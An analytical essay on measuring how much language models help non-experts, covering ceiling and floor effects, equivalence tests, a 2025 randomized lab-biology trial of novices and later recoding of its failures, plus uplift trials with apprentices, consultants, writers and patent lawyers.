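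Šimkovic and Träuble estimated a separate difficulty for each of the six moral dilemmas, then generated artificial ratings that contained the original effect, with progressively stronger ceilings. Their model still recovered the effect, though with more uncertainty as the ceiling became stronger. With a ceiling as strong as the replication's, the effect would probably still have been visible, so the ceiling was unlikely to explain the failure to replicate. They used the same model to create and analyse the ratings, which is a best case for recovering the effect, but a second model gave mostly similar results. Researchers with a null result near a ceiling could run the same check.

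If everyone in two groups has the maximum score, no model can estimate the difference between the groups from the scores alone. In the Tobit formula, the probability of being at the cap keeps rising as a group's underlying average, μ, rises. The scores therefore put no upper limit on either group's μ, and a huge difference between the groups fits them as well as no difference. A Bayesian version, which combines the data with prior assumptions, would still give an estimate, but its size would come from the assumptions.

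If 50 out of 50 assisted users pass, the true failure rate is probably below 6%, but researchers can't tell whether the users barely met the standard or far exceeded it. To find out, they need a harder test of the same skill or a finer measure of quality. Time, for example, is a poor measure if the fastest users are careless.

### Telling a measurement ceiling from a tool ceiling

Suppose partly trained users level off at 95% with a tool and experts score 97%. To find out whether the test is hiding a larger gap, researchers can give both groups, and unassisted users, a harder version, such as patients who are more difficult to scan. These are three possible results:

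| Unassisted | Assisted | Experts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 85% | Assisted users are close to expert level on the harder patients too |
| 50% | 60% | 85% | The easy test hid a large gap that the tool doesn't close |
| 2% | 3% | 4% | The harder test is too hard for everyone and has created a floor |

In the second case, the limit could come from the tool or from how people use it. If the tool is a language model answering questions, researchers can test it alone. If the model answers 62% of the hard questions correctly and its users 60%, the users may be following its advice. This is more likely if they get the same questions wrong as the model does. If the model alone scores 85% while its users still score 60%, training the users or changing the interface may help more than improving the model.

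Ultrasound software can't scan a patient alone, but a sonographer could follow its directions without using their own judgement. If the resulting clips were no better than the nurses' clips, the directions would probably be what limits their quality.

### Why "not significantly different from experts" doesn't mean equal

When groups are small, assisted users can perform much worse than experts and still be "not significantly different" from them. If 14 of 20 assisted users and 19 of 20 experts pass, their pass rates are 70% and 95%, but the p-value is about 0.09, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

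Equivalence testing requires positive evidence that two groups are similar. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, the first to rule out that assisted users are worse than experts by the margin or more, and the second to rule out that they are better by that much. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, researchers can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A noninferiority test uses only the first test, which is usually enough for a training tool because it isn't a problem if users outperform experts.

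Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and a trial finds pass rates of 95% for assisted users and 97% for experts. The conclusion depends on the size of the trial:

| People per group | 90% confidence interval for the difference, in points | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.6 to 2.6 | No | No |
| 400 | −4.3 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | −3.0 to −1.0 | Yes | Yes |

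With 100 people per group, the trial can establish neither a difference nor equivalence. With 2,000 per group, it establishes both, because assisted users do slightly worse than experts, but by less than the equivalence margin.

Near a ceiling, a margin of a few percentage points can allow a large relative increase in failures. If experts fail 3% of the time, a margin of 5 points allows assisted users to fail almost 8% of the time, more than two and a half times as often. When failures are serious, it may be better to define the margin as a ratio of failure rates.

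A ceiling can also make unequal groups look equivalent. In several of Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations, as scores bunched at one end of the scale, the measured difference between two groups shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed, even though the true difference stayed the same. The equivalence test therefore increasingly supported the wrong conclusion. The same thing could happen to the nurses who score 95% on easy patients and 60% on hard ones. With 400 people per group, they would test as equivalent to experts within 5 points on the easy patients but score 25 points below them on the hard ones.

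## The 2025 laboratory trial of language models with beginners

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory biology. More than 90% of the participants failed to reach the trial's endpoint, whether or not they had the models, which made any benefit hard to detect from that measure. Records of individual steps were more informative, but researchers who later checked the participants' notebooks found that the trial had recorded many failures at the wrong stage.

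### Eight weeks without instructions

The trial had 153 participants, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the main paper on the trial, people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could not join. About 81% of participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters.

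The trial had five tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The others were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification (measuring the amount of a molecule in a sample). Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, which stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it, and participants could repeat a task as often as time allowed.

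The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines to keep the control group from using AI. Neither group could ask outsiders for help. Four people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally for the study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who tested their samples did not. Each sample carried a code, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled those from the two groups together.

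### Four finishers against five

The endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the model group (5.2%) and five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) achieved it. The table compares these results with the rates the researchers had assumed when they chose the size of the trial.

| | Assumed: internet | Assumed: with models | Observed: internet | Observed: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
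| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% (42 of 76) | 69% (53 of 77) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% (14) | 16% (12) |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% (9) | 18% (14) |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% (5) | 5.2% (4) |

The researchers had expected the models to help most with cloning, by 27 percentage points, and hardly at all with cell culture, but the reverse happened. The paper describes cell culture as much easier for unaided beginners than anticipated, but the sample-size calculation had assumed almost exactly the success rate they achieved. Success rates were lower than expected for cloning and virus production.

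Outsiders were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the endpoint before the results were known. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) did best, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though the differences between types of forecaster were not statistically significant. The virologists' larger mistake was overestimating the unaided beginners, expecting more than four times as many to finish as actually did.

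With the assumed rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. With the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate to about 12%. Detecting that increase with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 400 people per group.

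The endpoint therefore had a floor effect, since 144 of the 153 participants failed. This left plenty of room to record a benefit, but there were too few successes to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. The result also does not show a limit on how much the tool can help. The trial had no expert benchmark, so it is unknown how far the assisted beginners were from qualified people on the same tasks.

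The result is still informative despite the floor effect. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with the models to 6.9 points better. This excludes both the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians, but it narrowly includes a doubling of the success rate.

Active Site attributes the small number of finishers to the fact that the chances of success on the three tasks multiply. This is true of conditional rates, but multiplying each group's overall rates gives only two or three finishers in the whole trial (1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the model group). Nine people actually finished, because those who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, and because only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production.

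### Planned and later analyses

The researchers registered the endpoint before the trial started, and a detailed analysis plan after it began but before the analysts learned who was in which group. Other analyses came later or were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, primary | No significant difference |
| Success on each task, all 153 people | Planned, secondary | Model group ahead on four of five tasks, none significant |
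| A milestone partway through each task | Planned | Model group ahead on three of four tasks, none significant |
| People who met the attendance rule | Planned, supporting | Significant gain in cell culture only |
| Time to success | Planned, exploratory | Cell culture about six days sooner |
| Progress through 22 steps | Exploratory | Model group ahead at 21 steps |
| Estimate pooled across tasks | After the results | 1.4 times the success rate, with wide uncertainty |

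The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. Among all participants, 69% passed with the models and 55% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who met the attendance rule, normally at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 (79.7%) passed with the models and 40 of 64 (62.5%) without (p = 0.025).

The change in the p-value is less important than it looks. The second analysis excludes 13 people from the model group and 12 from the internet group, including two from each group who had passed. It is also less reliable, because it selects people by their attendance after random assignment, and the models could have influenced who kept coming. The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. For four tasks, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125, and neither result meets it. They also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double both p-values.

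The model group also passed cell culture sooner. Half of the group had passed after 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group. Those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts with the models and four without. But participants worked on several tasks at once, so the number of days partly reflects how they divided their time.

Because there were so few successes on most tasks, the researchers then pooled all five in a Bayesian model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so a strong result on one raises the estimates for the others, and they allowed for some people being better at every task. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to the language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the Bayesian model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is in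 that range, and an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for finishing all three core tasks, although fewer people in the model group finished them. The apparent benefit comes from the results on single tasks and the assumption that effects carry over from one task to another. If the models helped with cell culture and hindered cloning, pooling the tasks would understate the difference between those effects.

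What a ratio means also depends on the success rate without the models. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group passed, so the models could not have multiplied the success rate by more than 1.8. In RNA quantification, 6.6% of that group passed, so more than four in five people would still fail if the models multiplied the rate by 2.6.

### Progress through 22 steps

For the step analysis, the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people had reached each one. A larger share of the model group did so at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary of the trial counts 17 steps and has the model group ahead at 16.)

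The lead at 21 of the 22 steps shows that the direction was consistent, but it can't be read as 21 separate findings, because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the four before it, so an early lead tends to persist. The same people also attempted all four tasks. If the steps were independent and the models made no difference, either group would lead at 21 or more steps about once in 90,000 trials, but that figure doesn't apply here.

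The ordinal regression uses the furthest step each person reached, so it doesn't count the same lead more than once within a task. The estimated probability that the models increased the odds of getting further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. An 81% probability is weak evidence by itself, since it leaves a 19% probability of no benefit or of harm, while 96% is roughly comparable to a one-sided p-value of 0.04. Together, the results make it fairly likely that the models helped people progress, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

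Some of that progress required little skill, because participants could complete seven of the 22 steps just by starting a task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. A model that made participants confident enough to begin would raise their scores on these steps without making them more competent.

The planned milestones were a stricter test because they required a measured result. In cell culture, 75% of the model group reached the milestone, compared with 64% of the internet group. The figures were 29% and 24% for cloning, 18% and 9% for RNA quantification, and 13% in both groups for virus production.

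In cloning, the model group was ahead at the milestone but not at the end. Of the 22 model users who reached the milestone, 12 finished (55%), compared with 14 of 18 in the internet group (78%). The models may have been unhelpful after the milestone, or they may have helped weaker participants reach it. With only 40 people, chance is also a reasonable explanation.

The milestone for virus production did not work as a halfway point. Fourteen people in the model group succeeded at the task but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The researchers had lowered the threshold for success but not the one for the milestone, which measured something different. They used an easier version of the milestone in the 22-step analysis, and their results for virus production depend on this choice more than a reader would expect from a simple count of steps.

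### Prerequisites and changes during the trial

Participants could work on several tasks in parallel, but there were limits on when they could start each one. They first had to reach an acceptable standard in the warm-up or spend ten days trying. Virus production followed cell culture. Cloning became available early because it takes longer, and RNA quantification became available only at session 23.

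The results for single tasks are hard to separate because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Virus production succeeded for 18% of the model group and 12% of the internet group, but more of the model group had passed cell culture. Among people who had passed, the rates were 26% (14 of 53) and 21% (9 of 42), so almost half of the 6-point difference comes from the number of people who got that far. The model group also tended to pass earlier, which left more time for further attempts. The people who passed in each group may also differ in skill.

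The researchers changed three standards during the study. On the second day, they added an easier standard for leaving the warm-up because few people were passing. They lowered the amount of product required in cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth because participants had received too little material to reach the original. All three changes applied to both groups, and the last came before unblinding, so nobody could have chosen it to favour the models. It could still have changed the size of the difference between the groups, since a benefit may be detectable at a lower threshold but not at one that is too hard to reach.

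The models also changed during the trial. The group gained access to GPT-5 at session 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35, so GPT-5 could have affected only the last 12 sessions. In an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, trial co-author Luca Righetti counts four launches of leading models during the trial. The results are therefore an average over the models people used during those eight weeks.

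### Did prior experience change the effect?

Among the main tasks, only cell culture had enough successes for the researchers to test whether biology experience changed how much people gained from the models. They found no significant effect (p = 0.27). Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the models' odds ratio by an estimated 0.68, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 1.36, so experience could have reduced the benefit substantially, made no difference, or increased it somewhat.

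The participants also varied little in experience. The median score on a 30-point experience survey was 3 in the internet group and 4 in the model group, with a standard deviation of less than 5 points. The test therefore compares beginners with slightly more experienced beginners, and it can't show whether a partly trained user, such as a technician with a year in a laboratory, would gain more.

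### How recoding moved the bottleneck

Before the hands-on part of cloning, participants had to choose materials and a method, a desk task where one might expect a model that reads and reasons well to help most. The trial's step analysis suggested that the model group had almost no trouble with this step. Sixty of the 77 people requested materials, and the researchers coded 56 of the requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the cloning, so nearly all the failures seemed to happen at the bench.

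*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reached a different conclusion from the same participants' records. The analysis, a joint project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, found that many participants had requested several options at once. The original coding gave them credit if the right options were included, but many then used the wrong ones in the laboratory.

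The team used each person's notebook to recode this stage by what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had made an unworkable choice, including the four already coded as wrong. Four more had made a workable choice but used the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded.

| Model group, cloning task | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
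| Used a workable choice and method | 56 (assumed) | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Pass rate for choice and method | 93% | 48% |
| Pass rate for hands-on work | 21% | 41% |
| Failures at choice or method | 4 | 31 |
| Failures at hands-on work | 44 | 17 |

The number of people who completed the task and the comparison between the groups haven't changed, but most of the failures are now in desk work instead of laboratory work. A reader of the original figures might have concluded that better advice could help at most four more people, and that the rest needed practical training.

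Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest possible hands-on success rate. They caution that nobody can know whether the people with an unworkable choice would have failed in the laboratory anyway. If those people were generally less careful or less skilled, the rate for the whole group would be lower than 41%.

Classifying people by their last attempt can also misclassify them. Someone who failed several times with a workable choice and then switched to an unworkable one counts as a failure of choice, although their first problem was practical. Someone who found a workable choice on the final afternoon counts as a hands-on failure, although they may only have run out of time. Recording every attempt separately would reveal both cases.

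The recoded counts cover only the model group, so they show where its members failed but not whether the models made those failures more or less common. The main paper reports that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but if the internet group was coded as generously, its figure is also too high. Fourteen people in the internet group completed cloning, but the number who had a workable approach is unknown. If 41% of those with a workable approach succeeded, as in the model group, about 34 people had one, and the models' advice may have done harm. If only 20 had one, the models improved people's choices, but the internet group did much better in the laboratory.

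The error also affects the step analysis, because one of the 22 steps was requesting the correct materials for cloning. Recoding both groups consistently could increase, reduce or eliminate the model group's lead at that step.

### Four explanations for the weak result

The beginners may have lacked manual skill that text on a screen couldn't supply, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which is consistent with people needing to see the work done. But cell culture depends heavily on manual technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group passed that task, and the models seemed to help most there. In cloning, the recoding leaves 17 failures at the hands-on stage instead of 44. Manual skill was still a serious obstacle in cloning, since most people with a workable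 approach failed, but it can't explain most of the failures.

Wrong advice is a better explanation for the cloning results. Rodriguez and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The main paper reports that model users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to submit a correct one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's two senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner has little basis for rejecting such an answer. But people in the internet group also had to choose without expert help, so wrong advice better explains why the models produced no gain than why success was so rare overall.

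Participants may also have used the models poorly. Righetti suggests in the METR essay that many were slow to learn how to get the most from them, and 40% never uploaded an image. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text). Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but this is a weak test because the confidence interval was wide and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality.

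Wrong advice and poor use are hard to tell apart, because a model that would answer a clear question correctly can give a bad answer to a vague one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than models from 2026. A trial of medical advice had a similar problem. Researchers inspected 30 conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes generated misleading information, according to a summary in Nature Asia (2026). To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same model both the participants' questions and an expert's versions of them, and compare the answers.

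The last explanation, low statistical power, is enough to explain why the trial might have missed a modest benefit at the endpoint. It doesn't explain the absence of the large gain that the researchers and forecasters expected, because the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. It also doesn't explain why the model group did no better at cloning, where the estimated effect was slightly negative.

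Wrong advice is the cause most likely to change with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and they expect future trials could find greater uplift. Their comparison tests only the models' answers, without people using them, so it doesn't measure how much greater the uplift would be. Before the recoding appeared, Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters who knew the trial's results to predict those of a repeat. The median forecast was that 7% of the model group would finish all the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

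The recoding is a reason to consider higher figures, but correcting the choices in cloning could raise the endpoint by only a limited amount. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed cloning instead of 12. However, only 14 people in the model group succeeded at virus production, so at most 14 of 77 (18%) could have finished all three core tasks unless more people had also succeeded at virus production.

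## How close language models bring non-specialists to expert work

The 2025 laboratory trial did not include experts. They are easier to include in trials of office work and written questions, and several of those trials have included them. But these trials cover only desk work, such as writing code or drafting documents, where a language model can produce much of the result itself.

### Apprentices on tasks beyond their training

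Apprentices close to qualifying are clearly partly trained users. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Germany sets the curriculum and examinations nationally, so the researchers could tell which tasks the apprentices had trained for and which went beyond their training.

Apprentices randomly received either a ChatGPT Pro account or no internet access, which is the rule in their own examinations. After a baseline task that everyone did unaided, each apprentice attempted three more. One was within the curriculum, and the other two needed skills that employers expect of early-career software or network engineers. The score was the percentage of available points.

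Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points across the three tasks, and by 26 to 31 points on the two that went beyond the curriculum. Brosch and colleagues say this roughly doubled performance. If so, apprentices earned about 30% of the points on the harder tasks without ChatGPT and about 60% with it, so the scale had plenty of room to show both improvement and remaining weakness.

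No engineers took the test, so we can't work out the gap share.

Gains tended to be larger on the tasks where unaided apprentices scored lowest. The largest gain was on the task within the curriculum, which is consistent with this trend because a task can be taught and still be hard to do without help.

Part of the improvement came from apprentices who would otherwise have left a task blank. ChatGPT increased the share who submitted a real answer, most on the task with the lowest unaided scores. Suppose half of unaided apprentices answer a task and score 40% on average, while 80% of assisted apprentices answer and score 60%. Counting blanks as zero, the average rises from 20% to 48%. Of those 28 percentage points, 12 come from more people answering (30% × 40%) and 16 from better answers (80% × 20%).

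Among apprentices who submitted an answer, those with ChatGPT also scored higher. Because only some apprentices submitted, this comparison is affected by selection, but it probably understates the benefit, since those who submitted only because they had ChatGPT are likely to be weaker and to lower the assisted group's average.

Apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more, mainly because of differences on the questions about using AI rather than those about understanding how it works. Schooling before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference. The control group had no internet access, so an ordinary web search might have produced some of the same gain.

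### Consultants doing a data scientist's work

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied consultants at the management consulting firm BCG. All had at least a bachelor's degree, but most had no coding experience. The researchers gave the control group online resources and recruited data scientists as a benchmark.

One group got access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The other group got 20 minutes of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. BCG's data scientists and OpenAI had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help at many points but couldn't solve them alone. The benchmark data scientists did the same tasks without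 AI.

The researchers set the data scientists' average score at zero. On this scale, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. As a group, the consultants with ChatGPT still did worse than the data scientists, and the difference was statistically significant.

Calculating the gap share requires the control group's scores as well as these gains. If the control group in coding averaged 60 points below the data scientists, a gain of 49 points would close 82% of the gap. If it averaged 100 points below, the same gain would close 49%. The 17-point gain in prediction could also have closed most of a small gap or a small part of a large one, but Wiles and colleagues report that a large gap remained.

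The consultants who started with some coding skill most resemble partly trained users. With ChatGPT, they did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics, but not in prediction. A little training could help people use the model much better, or these consultants could have been closer to the data scientists before they had any help. Their final scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and because the researchers didn't assign people to learn coding, the skilled consultants may have differed in other ways too. As in any comparison of small groups, a claim that they matched the experts would also need an equivalence margin.

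Dropout is another weakness. Wiles and colleagues give 573 as the sample in their summary, but describe a trial of 986 consultants and scored work from 487. The scores would understate ChatGPT's benefit if it encouraged weaker consultants to submit something, or if consultants in the control group submitted work only when they were confident in it. They would overstate the benefit if ChatGPT users gave up whenever the model failed.

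After the tasks, the ChatGPT group was worse than the control group at guessing which problems the model could solve. People who don't know a tool's weaknesses can't tell which of its answers to check, which is a problem at every stage of a job.

### Planning an article and writing it

The experiment with the clearest division into stages took place at IG, a British online trading company. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared employees whose usual jobs differed in how similar they were to the assigned work. Charter, a publication about work, describes three groups: web analysts, who write articles for IG's website as part of their job; marketing specialists, who do related work; and technology specialists, who were mostly software engineers and data scientists with no relevant experience. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group an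 AI tool built for the company.

The first stage was to plan an article, including its keywords and headings. Without AI, web analysts did this significantly better than the other two groups. With AI, the differences between the three groups effectively disappeared, according to Fortune (2026).

In the second stage, participants wrote the article, and the gap remained for the technology specialists. bobmorris.biz's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts*, which summarises the study, gives the technology specialists' average score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without. Marketing specialists with AI scored 3.92, close to the highest scorers.

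The AI tool closed none of the technology specialists' gap in writing. Their scores did not rise, so the exact expert benchmark hardly matters. Even with a benchmark of only 3.92, the share of the gap closed would be −0.04/0.50, or −8%, and a difference of 0.04 is small enough to treat as zero.

The tool can't fully explain this apparent ceiling, because marketing specialists used the same tool and scored half a point higher. The researchers concluded from interviews that people could plan an article if they recognised whether a suggested topic was good enough, but to write one they had to know how to convey the message. A technology specialist can ask for a better paragraph only after noticing that the first one is poor. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They could test it by giving some technology specialists a short course in what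 makes a good article, without changing the AI tool.

The groups may also have scored alike on planning because the graders' criteria for an outline were easy to meet with AI. In that case, the web analysts' outlines could still have been better in ways the graders didn't record. Researchers could check this by having equally skilled writers turn each group's outlines into articles and comparing the articles.

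An overall score for the finished article might have shown moderate help for the technology specialists, although they got a lot of help with planning and none with writing.

### Biology questions answered on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners using language models, beginners with only the internet, experts without models, and models alone. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the results don't measure laboratory skill.

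The beginners came from two groups. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience took on long coding tasks with or without models, usually one task each. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

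Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

The ratio doesn't show how many questions people got right. A fourfold rise could be from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. The question format can also make ratios large. In several question sets, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Suppose a question has eight statements and counts as right only if the person judges all eight correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 70% of the time, independently, gets 6% of the questions right (0.7⁸). At 85%, they get 27% right, so a 15-point improvement in judging statements more than quadruples the score.

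Differences in working conditions weaken the comparison with experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. A specialist who could solve a problem in two hours might fail it in 30 minutes. To find out how much of the beginners' lead came from having more time, researchers could give both groups the same limit, or let the experts continue and record their answers at several points. Zhang and colleagues already asked beginners for their best guess at regular intervals, which can show when using the models stopped improving their answers.

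Each of the ten non-scientists alternated between conditions, so differences in ability don't favour one condition. But ten people is a small sample, even if they answered hundreds of questions. Some participants in the study also had experience testing or prompting language models, so ordinary beginners may get less out of the same tools.

Anthropic has run related trials on its own models, in which novices worked on the planning stage of acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. With ten people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 20 points on the grading rubric, the confidence interval for the difference would extend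 about 19 points either way. Such a trial could detect a very large effect but couldn't measure it precisely.

Trials of written plans also need to count critical failures separately, because a model could raise the average score by making plans more complete without making any more of them workable. Even a workable plan still has to be carried out, and most participants in the laboratory trial failed to finish the practical tasks.

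### When the model alone beats the person using it

Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with access to language models did far better than people without them. But models working alone often scored higher than these beginners, so the beginners were not getting everything the models could provide.

A simple formula shows how people can lose accuracy. Let m be the share of questions the model answers correctly, k the share of its correct answers that the user keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects:

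assisted accuracy = m × k + (1 − m) × c

If the model is right 80% of the time, and a user keeps 70% of its correct answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones, the user scores 56% + 4%, or 60%. Copying every answer would score 80%. A user with better judgment, who keeps 95% of the correct answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones, scores 82%, slightly more than the model.

Users improve on a model only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. If the model is right 80% of the time, someone who fixes 30% of its errors must reject less than 7.5% of its correct answers to improve on it. If the model is right 95% of the time, that limit falls to about 1.6%. As models improve, a person with a little knowledge finds it harder to add anything by overruling them, even if that knowledge is real.

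The formula assumes that users get the same answer as the researchers, but a vague or incomplete question can produce a worse answer, as happened in the laboratory trial. In Zhang and colleagues' study, users also had several models and had to decide which answer to trust when the answers differed.

When a model alone outperforms its users, beginners who beat experts with its help may mostly be copying its answers. If so, they will lose their lead at any stage where the model can't do the work for them. Wiles and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tasks that ChatGPT couldn't complete alone.

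### Good work with AI and skill without it

In the consultants' trial, the ChatGPT group produced much better work than the control group but did no better on technical questions afterwards, when neither group could use the model. There was therefore no sign that people learned more from working with ChatGPT than from working with web pages, though both groups may have learned something from the hours they spent on data science problems.

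#### Three months of patent drafting

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers, reports a much longer trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Under the plan that Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, one group would use a specialised AI tool in tests and everyday work while the other worked without AI. Both groups would take tests at the start and three months later. Raters who didn't know who had used AI would score the work from 1 to 5 on qualities such as technical accuracy, completeness and clarity.

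AI improved lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, Market Business News reports. On a bell curve, 0.34 would move a median lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. Junior lawyers gained the most. The effect on speed is less clear. Based on the lawyers' own records, La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* estimates that AI saved about 10 minutes on a 112-minute task at the first test, but reports no conclusive saving at 90 days.

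The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Those who had been using the tool outperformed the control group by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The advantage was concentrated among lawyers with at least seven years of experience, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, but they produced more good reviews and more poor ones.

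The junior lawyers, who improved most with the tool, therefore retained the least improvement after it was removed. One explanation is that experienced lawyers can tell why a suggested change is better and remember the reason, while junior lawyers accept it and move on. The junior lawyers' results also varied more, which suggests that some of them did learn from the tool, and it would be useful to know how they used it.

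The pattern is much less certain than the improvement in drafts. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part. If those 91 were split two to one, as the registration planned, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is larger than the unaided effect. Adjusting for earlier scores can narrow the margin, but splitting the lawyers by experience widens it. The final test was also about reviewing, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better at drafting without AI. Google paid for the trial, and the firms do patent work for Google.

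#### Giving up sooner

Shorter experiments have had less favourable results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other practised without it. In the fraction trials, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

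| Trial | Solved, after practice without AI | Solved, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 73% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first trial exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but those with GPT-5 could pass this check without knowing fractions. The control group lost 41 of its 163 people and the AI group only 6 of 191, which left the control group with fewer weak participants. In the second trial, they used an unaided pretest instead and excluded about 12% of each group. The difference in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

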